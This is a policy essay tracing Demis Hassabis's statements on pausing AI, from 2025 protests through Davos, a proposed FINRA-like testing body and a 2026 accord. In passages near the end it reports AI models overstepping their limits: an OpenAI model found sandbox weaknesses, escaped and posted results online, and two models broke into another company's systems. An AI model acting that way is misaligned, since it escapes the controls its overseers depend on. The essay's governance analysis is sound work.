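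In his statements between 2023 and 2025 about the proposal, Hassabis said what the world needed but named nothing that Google would hand over. He could hardly have promised much on his own. Perrigo observes that AGI requires computing power that only a few giant companies have, which gives Google "more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit".

Perrigo's example is the pledge Hassabis obtained when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, that the company would never use DeepMind's AI for military purposes. Ten years later the pledge was gone, and Google was selling AI services to militaries, including those of the United States and Israel. Hassabis denied that he had compromised, saying that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could assume democratic values would win. He may well be right about that, but potential partners would see that Google's promises can lapse when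 circumstances change, so they would want a treaty. They would also see that China would be joining a laboratory alongside a supplier to the American military, whose best-known scientist sees AI partly as a means of defending the West.

A serious offer could begin with only part of a company's resources. Google could say, for instance, that it would put a tenth of its AI chips into a joint laboratory if two named rivals did the same, and that it would let inspectors count the chips. Governments would then have a number to negotiate over.

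## Davos 2026: a slower pace, and a pause if everyone joined

A joint laboratory would need a treaty and tens of billions of dollars. In September 2025, protesters outside Google DeepMind's London office asked Hassabis only for a public statement that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major labs agreed to stop too. Four months later at Davos, while still chief executive, he said he would advocate something close to this, but he did not commit the company to it. His remarks, which campaigners soon described as an agreement to pause, were probably his clearest public support for a pause since the interview with Fry.

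### The hunger strike in London

The protest began on 1 September 2025, when an activist named Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and called on the company to stop its work immediately. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Remmelt (2025) reposted Trazzi's announcement on LessWrong on 6 September as *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*.

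Trazzi wanted Google DeepMind to halt development if other companies did the same, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to AI* (2025). Particle's *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause* describes the demand as a promise to release no new frontier models if rival labs made the same promise. Trazzi's own wording was about development, and a promise about releases would be much weaker because it would not stop training.

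Within a week, he fainted and then ended his strike on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet planned to continue. Google DeepMind did not immediately respond, according to Particle.

The demand that Google pause if its competitors did too was harder to refuse than a demand to stop alone, because Hassabis had already talked about pausing near AGI, and Google could say yes without having to stop as long as its competitors kept going.

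### "A slightly slower pace"

Shortly before Davos, Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported that shortages of parts such as high-bandwidth memory, and a retreat from open research, had made it harder to scale AI quickly. Hassabis said of this unplanned slowdown that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast", since there was a lot to think through before AGI and not much time.

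On 20 January 2026, Hassabis went a little further on the panel with Amodei. After discussing competition between companies and between the United States and China, he said the world vitally needed some international understanding, for example on minimum safety standards for deploying AI. He then said that "a bit of a slightly slower pace" than the forecasts implied, including his own, would maybe be good, "so that we can get this right societally". In the World Economic Forum's transcript, he finishes by saying that this would require some coordination. In Digital Watch's version, he adds "that is hard".

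He endorsed a slowdown rather than a pause, and only very mildly, with "maybe", "a bit of" and "slightly" in one sentence. His reason was that society needed time to adapt. Later in the session he added a technical reason. He was sure the best minds could make AI systems safe if they had the time and worked together, but he thought it would be much harder if separate projects were racing each other.

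Amodei replied, "I prefer your timelines." He thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one or two years, or a little longer, while Hassabis gave a range of five to ten. If Amodei was right, slowing down to Hassabis's timeline would mean a delay of three to nine years, far more than "slightly slower".

Amodei then asked why the labs couldn't do that. Minton Beddoes, the moderator, told him, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei said they couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement with them. He proposed ending sales of advanced chips to China instead. He said that would leave a competition "between me and Demis", which he was very confident the two of them could work out. This oversimplified the problem, because chip controls would do nothing to slow OpenAI, xAI or Meta,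 and he didn't explain how he and Hassabis would deal with them.

At the end of the session, Minton Beddoes suggested everyone should hope AGI took longer. "I would prefer that," Hassabis answered, adding that it would be better for the world. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* attributes these words to Amodei, but both transcripts give them to Hassabis. This was his least hedged statement about pace on that stage, though it expressed a wish about how fast the technology arrives and didn't include what he would do about it. Minton Beddoes told the two men that they could do something about it, and the session ended there.

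Earlier in the same session, Hassabis had described Google DeepMind as the engine room of Google and said it was getting used to "shipping our models more and more quickly". His preference for a slower pace thus had no visible effect on what he was asking his staff to do, though wanting a slower race is consistent with trying to win the current one.

### What Emily Chang asked, and what he answered

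Hassabis's other statement came in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, which Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates to the same day. Robert Wright quotes much of the exchange in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, published that week. Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if every other large AI company in the world would agree to it. In Transformer's summary, her question covered every country as well as every company.

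"I think so," he said. He immediately turned to his old dream of scientific collaboration near AGI and the international laboratory modelled on CERN, where philosophers, social scientists and economists would work alongside technologists.

Hassabis affirmed that he would advocate a pause if everybody else was willing. He did not say that Google DeepMind would stop training, which is what Trazzi had asked for. The difference matters because Hassabis answered to Google's management, but could say what he personally favoured without anyone's approval. Still, a chief executive who argued for a worldwide pause would look absurd if his own company refused to join it.

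That afternoon, he could also have begun advocating for a pause, whatever his competitors thought. Google spent $13.1 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer, and could have used some of that to ask governments to negotiate one. He says he would support a pause if everyone agreed to it, and he has unusual access to the people who would have to agree, so he can at least try to persuade them.

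Hassabis then added that a pause would need international collaboration. If one company, one nation "or even the West" decided on it, he said, it would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. This went beyond Chang's question, which had already assumed that everyone was willing. The claim that a pause by anything less than the whole world would be pointless is much more debatable than the claim that a universal pause would be good.

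### A month later in Delhi

In February 2026, a BBC interviewer at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi asked Hassabis whether he could slow development himself to give specialists more time to work on the risks. He replied that his company could contribute but was only one participant among many, according to Bernama's *Google's AI boss calls for more research on threats posed by AI* (2026), which carries a Turkish news agency's summary of the interview.

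This exchange is more revealing than the one with Chang because the question did not assume that anyone else would stop. When Fry asked him something similar in 2022, he answered "Potentially". His answer in Delhi was close to a refusal. The competition had changed a great deal in those four years, and his view of what one lab could usefully do alone had apparently changed too.

He did ask for urgent research into people misusing AI and humans losing control of it, and for "smart regulation" aimed at "the real risks". At the same summit Michael Kratsios, head of the American delegation, said that the Trump administration firmly opposed global governance of AI. Hassabis's condition for a pause, that everyone join, therefore faced an obstacle in Washington as well as Beijing.

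### What the condition means for two labs

Transformer describes the executives at Davos as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the same comparison in July, as Hassabis himself did at Stanford. But a stag hunt, another game from game theory, looks very similar from outside, and a conditional promise is worth much more in it.

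Suppose two labs must each choose between slowing down and racing before knowing what the other will do. If both slow, each gets 4 points, because AGI arrives later but more safely. If both race, each gets 2. A lab that slows alone gets 0, since it loses its customers and the other lab takes the risks anyway. A lab that races while the other slows could get either 3 or 5.

| | The other lab slows | The other lab races |
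|---|---|---|
| This lab slows | 4 | 0 |
| This lab races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other lab slows. A lab that slows can expect 4*p* points. If a lab gets 3 points for racing alone, it can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* points from racing. Slowing is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* is at least 2/3.

This is the stag hunt, in which talking can help. If Google thinks a rival is 50% likely to slow, it expects 2 points from slowing and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If a believable statement by the rival raises that chance to 80%, Google expects 3.2 points from slowing and 2.8 from racing, so it slows. A lab that is sure the other will slow does best by slowing too, so no punishment is needed.

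If racing alone is worth 5, a lab that races can expect 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Slowing would match that only if *p* were at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. Racing is the better choice whatever the other lab does, so both race and get 2 each instead of the 4 each they would get if both slowed, which makes this a true prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down does not solve it, because a lab that believed its rival's promise would gain a point by breaking its own.

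The labs would then need enforcement. With a penalty of more than 1 point for racing alone, a lab would do better to slow than to race if its partner was certain to slow. A penalty of 2 would turn the game into the stag hunt, with the same threshold of 2/3. If inspectors caught only half the cheats, the penalties would have to be twice as large.

Whether the payoff for racing alone is 3 or 5 depends on what the winner gets. Nonzero quotes a 2023 presentation in which Anthropic told investors it believed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Anyone who believed that would put the payoff at 5 or higher. But the lead has kept changing hands since then, which is evidence against that belief. A lab's leaders might also put the payoff lower if they thought the winner could easily lose control of what it had built. If Hassabis meant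 what he told Chang, he would rather join a universal pause than race while everyone else paused, so his own payoffs are those of the stag hunt, though Alphabet's shareholders may rank the outcomes differently.

More rivals make the problem harder. Suppose Google faces five other labs, each decides independently, and any one of them racing would spoil the slowdown. The chance that all five slow must then be at least 2/3, so each must be about 92% likely to slow (0.92^5 ≈ 0.66). If each were 90% likely, the chance that all five slowed would be only 59%. With ten rivals, each must be about 96% likely to slow.

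Independence is probably the least realistic assumption here, since labs watch each other closely and one law could bind all the American ones. If the five always moved together, the threshold would fall back to 2/3. This is a strong argument for involving governments, separate from their power to punish cheats. It is also the more convincing part of Amodei's argument about chips, because an agreement is easier to reach when fewer competitors have to agree, even if nobody's preferences change.

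If every lab promises to slow down only after the others have, they can all keep racing without breaking their promises. To avoid this, they would need a common starting date, or one lab willing to slow down first for a short time.

The model's numbers are only illustrative, and real labs can slow by degrees instead of choosing between two options. Labs also differ. Google has a large advertising business and could probably afford a pause more easily than a lab that depends on income from its newest AI model. The payoffs also reflect only the labs' interests, although the risks fall on everyone.

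The labs also play more than once, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a lab may cooperate this year because it fears that cheating would make the others race next year. That could help with agreements about ordinary model releases. It would help less close to AGI, because a lab that expected to win permanently would have no reason to worry about the next round.

### The whole world, or minimum standards

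Hassabis told Chang that a pause needed the whole world. He presumably meant every country able to continue development, which for now means mainly the United States and China, plus a few places that have, or could host, enough computing power. Taken literally, his condition would also give a veto to countries that have no frontier lab and could not build one soon.

Even then, a smaller pause would not necessarily be useless. In the same interview, according to Stellar Moments, Hassabis said the leading Chinese companies were perhaps six months behind. If he was right, Western labs could have paused for a few months without falling behind. He also said that Chinese companies had not yet shown they could innovate beyond the frontier, and that DeepSeek had relied partly on the outputs of Western models. If so, a Western pause would slow the Chinese labs too, because they would have less to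 copy. It is hard to say how much, since companies that have always followed might learn to lead if they had to. But even if losing the lead outweighed the benefit of six months of extra safety research, the pause would have some use, whereas Hassabis said it would have none.

A single company can sometimes change government policy too. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios reports that this pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry, only two months after Kratsios's speech in Delhi. The government was probably reacting more to what the model could do than to Anthropic's restraint, so this is only partial evidence, but it suggests that a lab that stopped and explained why might move a government that had been ignoring general warnings.

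Hassabis softened his condition at the end of the sentence, saying that the world should agree "at least on some kind of minimum standards". He may have meant that the West could usefully pause if everybody else met some basic safety rules. That condition would be much easier to satisfy, and Google would have to stop while some competitors carried on under supervision. He may also have meant that if the world could not agree on a pause, it should at least agree on standards.

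The second reading is more likely. On the panel he had spoken of minimum standards "for deployment", and a month later in Delhi he asked for smart regulation. Such standards could be very useful. If every developer had to check that a model would not help anyone make a biological weapon, for instance, careless labs would lose some of the advantage they get from skipping that check. But a company could meet the standard, release its model and start training a larger one the same day. Minimum standards might delay some releases by weeks, while Chang had asked about halting the development of bigger models.

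So the two parts of his condition are hard to meet together. A pause that everyone agreed to would slow AI a great deal, but it is very unlikely. Universal agreement on minimum standards is less unlikely but might hardly slow AI at all, and the American position in Delhi ruled out even that for now.

### Whether it was too easy to say

Wright noticed that AI safety advocates had given Hassabis "an online ovation" for his answer to Chang, and he thought they were too impressed. In Nonzero he called the answer "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expected all the other players to agree any time soon.

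Wright did not think Hassabis was being insincere. In the same article, he chose Hassabis over Amodei and Altman as the person he would most trust with the planet's future, partly because Hassabis had long wanted international cooperation on AI. Wright's objection holds even if Hassabis was sincere, because what someone says he would do in a hypothetical situation tells us little about what he will do in the actual one.

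A public statement that a company would pause if others did is still useful, because anyone arranging a pause has to know who would join, and companies have reasons to keep quiet about it. Each may privately be willing to stop but believe the others would refuse. In the stag hunt, public statements can correct that mistake. They also make it more embarrassing to back out later and make other leaders' silence easier to notice. If a leader risks nothing by making such a statement, people can fairly ask why a rival won't.

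In London in February, marchers called on other chief executives, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, to support a pause in principle. PauseAI (2026), a group that wants a halt to frontier development, said Hassabis had already done so. On 21 March, a group called Stop The AI Race (2026) marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It wanted each chief executive to commit to stopping frontier development if every other lab in the world credibly did the same, with independent auditors to check. Futurism put the crowd at nearly 200. The writer Robin Sloan, who joined one of the group's marches, liked the demand because it was definite and the companies could conceivably meet it.

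Hassabis's hedged answer also benefited him by moving the campaign's pressure from Google to its competitors, although Google had not changed anything it was doing. Google was not on the route in March. Stop The AI Race told its supporters that "Demis has taken the first step" and that it was now the turn of Musk, Altman and Amodei.

People also overstated the answer when they repeated it. Trazzi wrote that Hassabis had "finally agreed that he would pause" if everyone else did, but Hassabis had said only that he thought he would advocate it. According to the invitation to the March protest, Amodei told Davos that he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. On the panel, Amodei said only that he was confident they could work out the competition between them. These versions could mislead a rival trying to learn what Google would accept.

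Trazzi has since become stricter, arguing in a later post that a chief executive who says what he "expects" has not committed to anything, and that the movement needs commitments. Companies can drop even published commitments, so a remark in an interview offers very little protection. Before the March protest, Anthropic dropped its safety policy's promise to pause, as Trazzi (2026) noted in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

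Wright's objection therefore has more force against what Hassabis said than against conditional promises in general. A rival could learn from the interview that he was not opposed to a pause in principle, but not which companies had to join, how long the pause should last, or whether a limit on the size of training runs would be enough. Hassabis could have answered these questions without slowing down. From June, he could also have discussed them with Anthropic, which that month became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios.

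## The July 2026 proposal for a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown

At Davos, Hassabis wanted a slower pace but did not say who might bring it about. Six months later, while still chief executive, he proposed an American standards body in an essay published on 14 July 2026. The body would test frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown if things became serious enough. Nearly all of the plan is about testing, and the slowdown takes up part of one sentence.

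### A month of improvised rules

The US government had improvised its approach throughout June. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order ruled out mandatory approval, according to The Decoder, and Google DeepMind had already agreed to pre-release reviews by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

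Later that month officials went much further and used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models. Anthropic temporarily disabled the models and spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, with no established procedure to follow. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown on Anthropic was "a bit of a wake-up call". Within weeks, the government had slowed two companies' releases without a settled plan, and both thought the measures excessive.

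On 17 June, the heads of several AI companies joined the G7 leaders for lunch at Evian in France. Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally cooperate closely with other democracies, and Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) points out that companies have a commercial interest in facing one set of rules instead of many. It recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society help write the standards and someone enforces them. Its model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering and which can blacklist countries that ignore its standards.

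In January Hassabis told Chang that a pause was no use unless the whole world agreed. By June he was asking for a coalition of democracies led by the United States, which is easier to assemble but leaves out China.

### What Hassabis thought was wrong

Hassabis had been briefing the Trump administration, rival labs and European officials for months before publishing the essay. In it, he argues that advances are "outpacing our understanding of the technology" while commercial and geopolitical competition pushes everyone on. He is confident that people can deal with the technical risks, but only if they give themselves "the time and space", which he says neither the field nor society is doing.

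Taken alone, this is an argument for slowing down now, but Hassabis recommends a milder response of "cautious optimism" and policies that reward responsible companies while still promoting innovation.

Hassabis treats cyberattacks as a present danger, biological and nuclear threats as possibly soon to follow, and the control of self-improving systems as a problem still to come. He told Axios that within 18 months such capabilities could be in open-source models that no government can control. He doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. This annoyed Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence. Hassabis had written that experts disagree, but didn't mention that their disagreement is over whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5% or at least 50%. Even the lower figure is far higher than regulators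 would accept in any other industry.

### How FINRA works

Hassabis modelled his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. FINRA writes rules of conduct, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. Expulsion effectively puts a firm out of the business. The members fund FINRA, mainly through fees.

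FINRA gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. This arrangement rests on a 1938 law in which Congress allowed associations of this kind. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers in this way. Kahn overlooks some similar arrangements, such as the industry-funded body that sets reliability rules for the electric grid under a federal energy regulator, but Congress passed a law first in those cases too.

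Firms can't ignore FINRA because they need to be members to trade, but an AI standards body would have no such power over labs until someone gave it that power.

### From benchmark scores to market access

Under the proposal, a model would count as frontier-class if it scored above set thresholds on benchmarks, which are standard collections of test tasks. The standards body would choose the benchmarks and keep updating them. Any organisation with a frontier-class model would be a frontier lab, whatever its country and whether or not it let outsiders download the model. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

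Scores are a sensible basis for defining frontier-class models, because a definition based on computing power would soon be out of date. But if the thresholds rise along with the best models, a model that counted as frontier-class in July 2026 might be exempt by early 2028, even though it would be just as good at breaking into computer systems. The body would therefore need some fixed thresholds for dangerous abilities as well as moving ones for general ability, a distinction Hassabis does not discuss.

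Frontier labs would at first hand over their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Kahn wrote "at least 30 days", and Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) gives a flat 30 days. Both are stricter than Hassabis's own wording, which would let a lab submit a model a week before launch. Trump's June order had the same limit, and Google had already agreed to reviews by CAISI, so this stage would have required very little of Google that it wasn't already doing.

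The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, with federal agencies and the national laboratories helping on matters of national security. It could also test whether AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, try to deceive people or get around their safety guardrails. The labs would help develop the first tests. Eventually the body would write its own and keep them secret from the labs, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass without making it safer. Hassabis suggests revising the tests quarterly at first. He also wants the body to encourage labs to publish model cards, vet key staff and put enough resources into safety research.

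Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the United States. This is the strongest part of the plan, since few companies would want to lose American customers. But Hassabis gives no date for this requirement and does not say who would judge whether the tests had met that standard. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told reporters that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones, along with independent audits.

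The requirement would also apply to foreign companies with American customers. Kahn compares this to medicines, where many countries rely on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration. He adds that the requirement would not affect a model that a foreign government built for its own army, because that government would not care about selling to Americans.

### The clause on slowing down

Hassabis writes that the framework could extend, if the situation were serious enough, to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". "Development" presumably includes training, so the slowdown would involve more than delaying releases. He also no longer requires the whole world to take part, because a slowdown among frontier labs needs only the organisations whose models meet the benchmarks.

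He does not describe a trigger for a slowdown beyond the seriousness of the situation, which is odd because the rest of the plan emphasizes measurement. The body could adopt a rule to call for a slowdown if, for example, a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus and nobody could reliably block it from doing so. Labs would then know in advance what might trigger a slowdown, and outsiders could tell if the body ignored its own rule.

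The phrase "if deemed necessary" also doesn't specify who would decide. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Such a board could in principle outvote the labs. But if the body worked like FINRA, a federal agency would have to approve its important rules, and a president who thought the country was in a race with China could press that agency to withhold approval.

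As with the pause he described to Fry in 2022, he doesn't say how long a slowdown would last or what would end it.

Enforcement is the proposal's weakest point. Barring a model from the market punishes a lab only at release, but a slowdown in development has to work much earlier. Under the rules in the essay, a lab could ignore a request to train more slowly without penalty, as long as its released models passed their tests. The body could threaten to reject every new model from a lab that kept training at full speed, which would be a heavy penalty, but Hassabis does not propose this.

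He also doesn't mention verification. If the body asked each lab to halve the computing power it used for training, it would need to know how much each lab had been using. It would also have to distinguish training from answering customers, which can run on the same chips. Inspectors who see a finished model a few weeks before launch could not determine either of these things. Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, doubted for similar reasons that the body could enact, verify or enforce a slowdown.

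A Chinese lab would have even less reason to comply. It might take an American test to win American customers, but it would hardly slow its training because an American organisation asked. Three days after the essay appeared, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal. If only American labs had slowed down then, they would have had a competitor close behind. Hassabis hopes the American framework will lead to shared international standards, but he leaves that until after the body is running.

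The clause could still help with one practical obstacle, which is that competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking American competition law. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that stock exchanges could fix brokers' commissions without breaking that law, because the SEC supervised the practice. A standards body under federal supervision might give AI labs similar protection, if Congress granted the supervisor enough authority. The labs would then have one less good reason to avoid discussing a slowdown with each other.

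### Models that never go on sale

Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, asked whether a lab would escape the scheme if it never released its best model and used it only internally to develop more powerful AI. It seems so, because both the voluntary review and the later requirement apply to models intended for public release. This is a serious gap, since a lab pursuing recursive self-improvement, one of the dangers Hassabis lists, would probably use its best model this way.

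Unreleased models can already cause trouble, as a case Kahn reported the following week shows. OpenAI was testing a powerful model internally in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the wider internet. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, then used them to get out and post the results on GitHub. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and built new safeguards. A review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the escape.

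The practices Hassabis wants to encourage, such as strong internal security, would help stop outsiders from stealing an unreleased model but would do little about how the lab itself used it. A better rule would have labs report a model as soon as it crossed the benchmark threshold, whether or not they planned to sell it. This seemingly small change would also give the body the early information it would need to coordinate a slowdown.

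### A mild remedy for a severe danger

Connor Leahy, who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, agreed with Hassabis that the risks required urgent action. But he wanted governments to impose a ban instead of handing regulatory power to the industry through a self-regulatory organisation. Scher also thought a halt and a long-term international treaty were needed for a technology that would arrive within a few years and have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Soares complained that the body would find out whether models were dangerous but had no plan for what to do if they were.

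Soares's complaint is fair about everything before the later, mandatory stage, but not quite fair to that stage itself, when a dangerous model would fail its tests and stay off the American market. The complaint is also fair about a model that is dangerous just by existing, because someone could steal it or it could escape. The most prominent alternative that summer was "Plan A", a blueprint from a group of influential researchers, which Semafor describes as calling for international coordination to delay the development of superintelligence.

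The best defence of the weaker plan is political. Trump's officials had repeatedly rejected a licensing system for AI, and Kahn thought an arm's-length body that began with voluntary tests, at the industry's expense, might be the most this administration would accept. A competent testing body would also produce the evidence governments would want before agreeing to anything as drastic as a halt. This defence only works if somebody creates the body soon and gives it real powers later. Without those powers, the labs could still point to the body as proof that someone was dealing with the problem.

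### Who would control the regulator

FINRA's record gives some reason to worry that the industry would end up controlling its own regulator, a problem economists call regulatory capture. Kahn notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokers who fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities lawyers, used public records to identify at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

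An AI standards body might be easier to capture than FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single one can threaten its budget. If five frontier labs shared the AI body's costs equally, each would provide a fifth of its money. The body would also depend on them for models to test and for many of the people qualified to test them. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, thought that FINRA was a poor model for this reason and that a self-regulatory body could not replace full government action. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of finance, but allows self-regulation a narrow role under public oversight.

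Capture can also happen through rules that are too demanding. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers don't. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models answers much of this objection, but a small company would lose the exemption just as it became a threat to the large ones. The independent majority on the board would also help, if its members did not rely on the labs for research funding or future jobs.

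The opposite danger is that politicians control the regulator. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for independent standards and audits rather than a regulator under the White House. That fear was reasonable after officials froze one company's models almost overnight in June. Some distance from the government would protect the body's technical judgements from political pressure, but it would also make it harder for the body to order five of the richest companies in the world to slow down.

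### What became of the plan

The proposal quickly drew praise, much of it from competitors. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, endorsed it, and Altman and Musk each called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent" and said that everyone at the frontier now agreed on outside testing.

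Amodei, Altman and Hassabis disagreed about who should have final authority. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from the day it began work. Altman favoured an international forum under American leadership that would certify countries and companies. Hassabis's plan initially required the least of the labs, which probably made it more popular.

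The administration had a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal, and Hassabis was about to visit Washington to lobby for his version. He had told Axios that he was hearing "very positive" things from officials and hoped to see the body working "before year-end". On 23 July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that industry and government could soon converge on something like FINRA.

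Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. It was still stalled on 28 August, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026). Even a signed order might not have been enough, because a president can set up a voluntary body, but a rule that kept untested models off the American market would probably have needed a new law.

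On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. Pichai signed for Google. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

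The accord contains no standards body, no test that a model must pass, no slowdown and no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and wanted "tremendous self-regulation" (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). Its controls apply while a company trains a model as well as after release, which improves on Hassabis's plan because they would cover the internal models that worried Tyre. But a company's own auditor cannot see what its rivals are doing and could not coordinate anything among them. By early December there was still no public sign of the body that Hassabis had hoped would be running by the end of the year.

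### The October remarks on regulation

Speaking to The Wall Street Journal in October, two months after he became chair, Hassabis warned against regulating AI before people understand it. According to 程, Hassabis had a low opinion of the bills that regulators around the world were hurrying to write.

Opposing a bill that fixes detailed technical rules in law is compatible with the mechanism he proposed in July. He wanted experts to try out their tests on a voluntary basis before anyone made them compulsory, and to revise them every few months, which legislators can't do with a statute.

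His October position is harder to reconcile with his diagnosis. In July he said the gap between progress and understanding was a reason for urgent action, but in October he cited much the same gap as a reason to hold off. The body that was supposed to narrow it had not opened, and he now expected AGI in two to three years. In the same interview he said the public was not at all prepared for what AGI would do to society. If lawmakers wait until they understand the technology, and nobody builds the institution that would help them, AGI may well arrive before they understand it.

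A clumsy testing rule is also easier to reverse than the harm from having no rule. Congress can repeal the rule after a year or two, at some expense to the companies, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, as Hassabis said of open models in 2024. He could have reconciled the two positions by naming a law he would support, such as a short one that gave a standards body the right to inspect frontier models during training and left the technical details to its experts.

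## Google DeepMind researchers on pacing AI development

Hassabis's July essay mentioned a coordinated slowdown but did not explain how to carry one out. Two weeks later, on 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs signed a public statement saying the tools for such a slowdown do not exist and asking the US government to help develop them. Many of Google DeepMind's safety researchers signed it. Fifteen months earlier, several of them had published a technical plan for making AGI safe that did not depend on a slowdown.

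### What the statement asks for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) starts from leading AI companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and society might need "the option to buy time". Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

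The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. Wildeford, who had criticised Hassabis's FINRA model, said many of the signatories he had talked to wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, and didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

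The word "pace" allowed people to sign even if they thought a slowdown would be premature. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, considers this one of its main strengths. But the word also leaves the request unclear. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes pacing to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. A regulator would then need reliable tests of models during training. The phrase "automated AI development" could also more narrowly mean using AI to build AI. Inspectors would then also have to spot AI agents running experiments, which a cap on training run size would miss.

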